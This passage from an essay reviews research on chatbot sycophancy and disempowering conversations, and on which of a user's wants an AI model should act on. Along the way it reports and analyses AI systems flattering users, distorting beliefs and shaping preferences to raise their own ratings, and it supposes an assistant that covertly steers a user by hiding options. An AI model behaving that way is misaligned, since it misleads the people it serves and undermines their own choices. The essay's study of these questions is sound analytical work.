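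In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each person got one of two versions of the chatbot at random. According to a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version had to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

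People who talked to the agreeable version came to think they were more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9 percent higher, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum, read a single reply, and then wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the AI system less, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

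Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups may therefore come as much from the critical chatbot's disapproval as from the agreeable one's flattery. More importantly, nobody established who had been at fault in the 800 real conflicts. A woman whose friend had treated her badly might have gained a more accurate view from the agreeable chatbot and been misled by the critical one. This is less of a problem in the experiments with imagined disputes because the forum had judged who was at fault, though a critic could dispute its verdict.

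People like a chatbot that agrees with them, and its agreement changes what they think and intend to do. The study doesn't show whether they would regret these changes, because the researchers collected the ratings and the intentions in the same sitting and didn't ask anyone a month later whether they wished they had apologised.

### Conversations that people came to regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for regret in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with inaccurate beliefs about reality, with value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such effects.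 For example, they looked for people who kept asking Claude whether they were in the wrong and accepted its answer, or who had it write every message to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, though that would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 percent of those about software. Another Claude model classified the conversations. Its answer was within one level of a person's on more than 95 percent of test cases, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

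Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But the share was much lower than average where there were signs that people had actually acted against their own values. Some of these people had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

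Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people approve of something at the time and later reject it by their own standards. But the high and low ratings come from different conversations, so nobody knows whether the people with regrets had been pleased before they sent the message. The researchers also used expressions of regret as one of the signs to pick out these cases, and people who say they regret a conversation would be expected to give it a thumbs-down. Users who rate conversations may also not be typical.

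The researchers' three kinds of distortion also need different evidence. If Claude tells a man that his neighbours are spying on him, someone can check whether they are. Sharma and colleagues found that people who had adopted such beliefs mostly went on believing them and rated the conversations more highly than average, so their approval isn't evidence that the conversations were free of distortion. The woman who says "it wasn't me" is judging by her own standard, so an outsider doesn't need a theory of her real interests.

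Value judgments are harder to assess. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her sister is selfish, Claude says yes, and she agrees. To call her judgment inauthentic, a researcher would have to know what she would have thought if Claude hadn't answered, and why that view would have been more her own. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, the ideal chatbot helps people clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. Many people would accept this ideal of independence, but not everyone shares it. A novice in a monastery may want a wiser person to tell her what to do, and may stand by that wish after years of thought. The researchers accept that deferring to others isn't bad in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

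The researchers also checked whether a preference model would pass on people's apparent taste for disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit such replies, had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. This model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as replies chosen at random. So training on human preferences doesn't automatically make a chatbot more disempowering, though in this test the preference model did little to prevent disempowering replies.

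### What a machine would learn in the overtime case

Suppose the woman in the overtime case watches videos about new cars on her breaks. A recommender would correctly predict that she will watch more of them. Her viewing record would contain nothing about her evenings with her children, because there are no videos of those for her to choose. If the videos also help sustain her desire for a new car, the recommender would be learning from a desire it had helped produce.

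Suppose she gives a chatbot her estimate of the repair bill before anyone has corrected it, and asks whether to sign up for Saturday shifts. The chatbot offers two replies, one saying that she works hard and deserves a new car, the other that the estimate sounds high and she should ask a mechanic. She might well give the first a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. Once she has seen the invoices, she could agree that the second reply was better, at least about the repairs, without accepting anyone else's view of how she should live.

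Her ratings would help less with the choice between the car and the evenings. She will probably like a reply that favours the car if she asks about the shifts while looking at new cars, and one that tells her to stay at home if she asks on the quiet evening, just after saying that she would rather be with her children. A chatbot trained on both ratings would learn to agree with whatever she had just said. Someone would have to ask her again, after she had followed the advice for a few months, to find out which advice she was glad to have had.

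## Which wants an AI system should act on

A chatbot that agrees with whatever the woman in the overtime case said last would be a poor adviser. Suppose she asks an AI assistant to find her more Saturday shifts before anyone has corrected her estimate of the repair bill. The assistant can read her employer's rota and book shifts for her. It could do what she asks, go by her past choices, act on what she would endorse after thinking it over, or follow norms for how a good assistant behaves, which may not match any of her preferences.

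Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave a version of the third answer in 2004. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want, where their wishes agreed, if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel compared a wider range of possible targets, including instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He argued that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reply that nobody knows how to put either idea into practice. They argue that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their roles, and that people should agree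 on these norms.

### Requests and past choices

The best argument for doing what the woman asks is that she can predict the result and complain if she doesn't get it. She can tell at once if the assistant books the wrong day, but if it acts on a theory of what she really wants, she may never learn that this is why her Saturdays are free.

But a request can rest on a false belief, as hers does, and it always leaves something out. She probably doesn't mean the Saturday of her daughter's birthday. A person's requests can also conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are sincere, so an assistant following the rule "do what the user says"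 would still have to choose between them.

An assistant that learns from behaviour needs fewer instructions and can take account of things people do but wouldn't think to mention. It needs a model of how wants lead to choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain the most common such model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the expected value of the option to the person and *β* measures how reliably she picks what she values more. When there are two options, the odds of choosing the first are exp(*β* × (the first option's value − the second's)).

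Suppose the woman has accepted nine of every ten shifts her employer offered. The odds are 9 to 1, so *β* times the difference in value between a shift and an evening at home must be about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. If *β* is 1, a shift is worth 2.2 units more to her than an evening at home. If *β* is one half, it is worth 4.4 units more. If *β* is −1, she tends to choose what she values less, and the evening at home is worth 2.2 units more than the shift. All three explanations fit her record equally well.

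According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even a preference for simpler explanations won't rule out the last one, absurd as it sounds. Engineers therefore have to assume that people mostly choose what they want. That assumption is sensible for fruit, but the woman's critics and defenders disagree about whether it holds for her overtime, so the assistant can't learn the answer from her bookings.

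Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning people's preferences from their choices for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort. The assistant could reasonably learn from past bookings that she prefers early shifts to late ones.

### Helping people reflect

Acting on what the woman would endorse allows for her mistakes without imposing someone else's standard. But nobody knows what she would endorse, and the answer may depend on how she reaches it. An assistant that acts on its guess also does what Berlin warned against, because it overrides her in the name of a hypothetical self. Yudkowsky's proposal has this problem on a much larger scale.

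Having the person do the reflecting avoids some of the guesswork. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system for this and tested it with 21 people at the University of Waterloo. The participants watched a software agent pick apples in a small grid world, where other agents owned some of the orchards, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully.

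Each participant first commented on a few varied examples. A language model then guessed which features the participant was using and suggested others. The participant said which of these mattered and why. Anyone whose idea of respect had changed could go through the examples again, and 7 of the 21 did. Next, the system asked about the case it was most uncertain about. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to predict how the participant would judge new cases.

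Its predictions scored 68 percent, on a measure where guessing would score 50. A version that had the participants' comments on examples but not the reflective conversation scored 59. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. The two versions scored 65 and 53 percent, though with so few people the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

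The participants had different ideas of respect. They used twelve features between them, and only two people used the same set. A conventional neural network trained on everyone's answers did no better than guessing, which suggests that a system designed for an "average user" would have served few of them well. The reflective method had less of an advantage in the second study, where people agreed more. Networks trained on 30 answers from each person reached 79 percent accuracy in that study, though the reflective method had used only six examples.

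Several participants said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues count this in favour of the method. They may be right, since a friend can also help by mentioning something one hadn't thought of. But participants judged the test cases after the conversation, so the system was predicting views that it had helped to form. It could score highly whether it had helped someone discover what she cared about or given her something new to care about. Asking participants again a month later would help, as would giving some of them irrelevant suggestions to see whether they adopted those too.

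Judging an apple-picker for fifteen minutes is also much easier than deciding how to spend one's evenings. The study shows that a short conversation can help a machine predict someone's judgments, which is useful, but not that people make better decisions about their lives after talking to the machine.

### Norms and values

A person who compares two chatbot replies for harmlessness is judging which one better meets a standard, not which one she would like to receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that companies already train chatbots towards norms, although the companies describe this as learning people's preferences.

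Norms have the advantage of applying even when there may be no preference to satisfy, as when Alice's two instructions conflict or the woman can't decide between the car and her evenings. An assistant can still treat them well or badly. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It gives weight to the values behind the person's request, avoids manipulating them, and respects other people's interests.

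People disagree, though, about what makes a good assistant. Some would like it to be frank, and others would like it to be discreet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all stakeholders to negotiate the standards, and expect these to differ between systems. A user who wants a discreet assistant may still get a frank one. To put her values ahead of her immediate request, the assistant also has to know what her values are.

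In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) try to say what an AI system would have to know to decide which wants to act on. Like Sen, they object that choices don't reveal a person's reasons. A man who puts his career before his relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Written principles don't solve the problem either. Suppose a chatbot is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving him the answers would help him pass, but refusing might help him learn, and the word "helpful" doesn't settle which matters more.

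Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value". These would represent why a person values something and how it relates to her other values, and would restrict what can count as a value. One approach they describe counts only what is part of living well, so it would exclude acquiring wealth, which is a means to other things. If a user says she wants to be healthy, an assistant with such a model might learn that she cares about vitality and enjoying exercise, and so not try to maximise her lifespan.

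Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some at first wanted it to quote the Bible to her. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they mentioned things like her opportunities to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and an algorithm combined these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. Of the participants, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, although a fair procedure can still pick the wrong values.

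Edelman and colleagues say they impose no single vision of how to live, and compare their models to a grammar, which limits how people can speak but not what they say. The comparison is too modest, because they also want to separate values such as love, responsibility and community from tastes, fads and addictions, which has something in common with Marcuse's separation of true needs from false ones. In the overtime case, time with her children would easily qualify as a value, while the new car looks like a taste. But she might say that she likes arriving at work in something she isn't ashamed of. If the assistant gave the car less weight because it looks like a taste, it would have taken a side before she had explained what the car means to her.

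The proposal would let users inspect and dispute what the system had recorded as their values, an important safeguard that Marcuse's lacked. But Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Kanwal and Tran complain that the proposal describes what coherent values would look like but not how to train a system to respect them.

### When the system changes what people want

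All four answers become harder to apply if the assistant affects what the woman wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on past ratings as optimising a snapshot of preferences while its users and the world keep changing. The chatbot may be causing some of that change.

Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically. Their reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the system's actions can change that state. The same action can therefore get different scores depending on which version of the person evaluates it, whereas the usual model scores everything the system does with a single reward function.

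In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He now rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist, and he would then rate it at +100. Suppose the system acts on two days, one day is enough to convert him, and showing him nothing always scores zero.

| Whose preferences count | Conspiracy theories on both days | Nothing on either day |
|---|---|---|
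| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 = −200 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 = +200 | 0 |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 = 0 | 0 |

The system should leave Bob alone if his earlier preferences are the standard, and convert him if his later ones are. If each day is scored by the preferences he has that day, the options tie, but adding a third day would put conversion ahead by 100. Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained on clicks over a long period come closest to this day-by-day scoring. Chatbots trained on ratings that people give after reading a reply come closer to scoring by Bob's preferences at the end, which gives the system even more reason to influence him.

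Following a person's earlier preferences doesn't work as a general rule, though most readers will side with the earlier Bob. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at first, the system would keep him one, and would try to win him back if he started to have doubts. Following earlier preferences can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would hate the life once he had it.

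Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Over a single day, converting Bob loses 100 points and gains nothing if each day is scored by his preferences at the time, so a short-sighted system would leave him alone. But it would also choose clickbait, which gets attention today and makes people trust its recommendations less tomorrow.

We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. Suppose the system persuades a man to practise the piano, which he hates on the first day and loves on the second. The table would be the same, but many people would side with the later man. To tell the cases apart, we need to know whether each man learned something or the system wore him down, and whether what he came to want is worth wanting. The women in Nussbaum's desert village also had new wants after the programme, and few people think the programme should have acted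 on their old ones.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. They class coherent extrapolated volition with proposals that pick one set of preferences as correct, a choice that requires a moral judgment the mathematics doesn't provide. Under their most cautious rule, the system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the outcome at least as good as the result of doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it would also stop anyone from encouraging the pianist.

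Kanwal and Tran think that such caution misses the point, because interaction always helps form preferences and there is no neutral way to design an assistant. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and general values. In their example of a conflict between these, which is close to the overtime case, a person works more to support her family, and the extra work undermines the family life it was meant to support.

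They would restrict how a system may change someone. It shouldn't increase the conflict between her different kinds of preference, or shift them too far or too fast compared with how they would otherwise have developed. Looking back, she should be able to endorse the change. The system shouldn't worsen the factual errors behind her preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

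A lot of research supports their broad claim that people form preferences partly by acting and using tools. Their evidence that AI systems shape preferences on a large scale is weaker. For example, they cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw changed the emotions they expressed. That is an effect on mood, and it doesn't show that people's wants changed.

The restrictions also depend on choices that Kanwal and Tran leave open. Once converted, Bob approves of his conversion, so requiring later endorsement wouldn't protect him. The limit on influence might, but someone has to decide how much influence is too much and what to compare it with. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing it with no intervention would be wrong for people whose present preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The restriction on factual error is the easiest to justify, because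 it doesn't require anyone to decide how another person should live.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies that run chatbots have to decide how their models should behave even though philosophers disagree. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out those decisions, and both combine several of the four answers.

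Anthropic asks Claude to avoid reading requests too literally or too loosely, and to consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. OpenAI similarly asks its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, without going beyond what the user plausibly intends.

The constitution and the Model Spec differ more in how they describe the user's good. The constitution says Claude should care about a person's long-term well-being. The Model Spec warns models against pursuing goals of their own, and treats the user's long-term goals mainly as a reason to speak up. If a conversation seems to be heading away from those goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. The practical difference may be small, because Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. When something is legal and dangerous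 only to the person who wants to do it, the constitution says Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy. Both documents also warn against moralising.

Anthropic applies a version of the third answer to reliance. It judges whether someone's dependence on Claude is acceptable largely by whether she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for working code, for instance, may not want to learn programming. OpenAI tells its models not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence, and not to treat keeping people engaged as a goal. Anthropic's test fits more cases, but the model usually has to guess what the person would endorse.

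Edelman and colleagues list the Model Spec among the approaches that put values into text without giving them enough structure. Their criticism applies to parts of both documents. A request for more overtime could involve the user's autonomy, long-term well-being and deeper goals, and neither company says exactly how much each should count. A defender could reply that codes of conduct for doctors and lawyers also leave room for judgment. But patients can usually ask a doctor for her reasons and see another doctor if those reasons don't satisfy them. It matters whether users can do the same with a chatbot, and whether the models behave as the documents ask.

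### The request for more shifts

When the woman asks for more Saturdays, she says she wants a new car because the old one would cost so much to repair. The assistant can see her garage invoices, which suggest her estimate is far too high. The four answers would lead the assistant to do different things.

| What the assistant goes by | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| Her request | Book the Saturday shifts that are available |
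| Her past choices | Book them, and perhaps suggest weekday shifts too |
| What she would endorse on reflection | Go through the costs and her plans with her before booking |
| Norms for a good assistant | Tell her about the invoices, then book the shifts if she still wants them |

Correcting the repair figure needs the least justification. The assistant only has to know that she is relying on a number that is probably wrong, not whether a new car is good for her. Someone who favours following requests can accept the correction because it doesn't prevent her from getting the shifts. It may change what she wants, but it does so by giving her a reason she can check. The assistant should mention that last year's invoices might not predict next year's repairs, and it shouldn't raise the subject again every time she books.

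The wording of a question can influence the answer. The assistant can ask "Do you want every Saturday, or should I keep some free?" to get a detail missing from her request. But if it asks "Wouldn't you rather be with your children?", it suggests an answer, which she may give because she thinks a good mother should. Blair and colleagues' participants changed their definitions after much milder suggestions. It would be fairer to show her the extra pay and the extra hours side by side and ask whether she wants to go ahead. If she says "just book them", the assistant can take that as her answer.

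Refusing to book the shifts is harder to defend. The assistant would need a theory of what is good for her and a reason to enforce it, and it knows less about her evenings than she does. It would have a better case if she had told it last month not to let her take any more Saturdays, because then, like Alice's assistant, it would have an earlier instruction to weigh against the new one. Reminding her of it would clearly be right, but whether to hold her to it depends on whether she meant to bind herself or was only complaining after a long week. If she drives a forklift and another shift would leave her too tired to do it safely, the assistant can refuse because of the danger to her colleagues, without claiming to know what she really wants.

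Steering her secretly would be worse than refusing. If the assistant put the Saturday shifts at the bottom of the list, or told her there were none, she couldn't object, because she wouldn't know it had happened. If it refused openly, she could still go to the rota and book the shifts herself. The same applies to steering her towards overtime. If her employer pays for the assistant and has it greet her with pictures of new cars whenever the factory is short of staff, the assistant is shaping her wants for the employer's benefit, and her next request for overtime is weaker evidence of what she would want without the pictures.

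Suppose she sees the invoices, thinks for a moment and asks for the Saturdays anyway. The assistant should book them, and give this informed choice more weight than her earlier ones when predicting what she wants next time.
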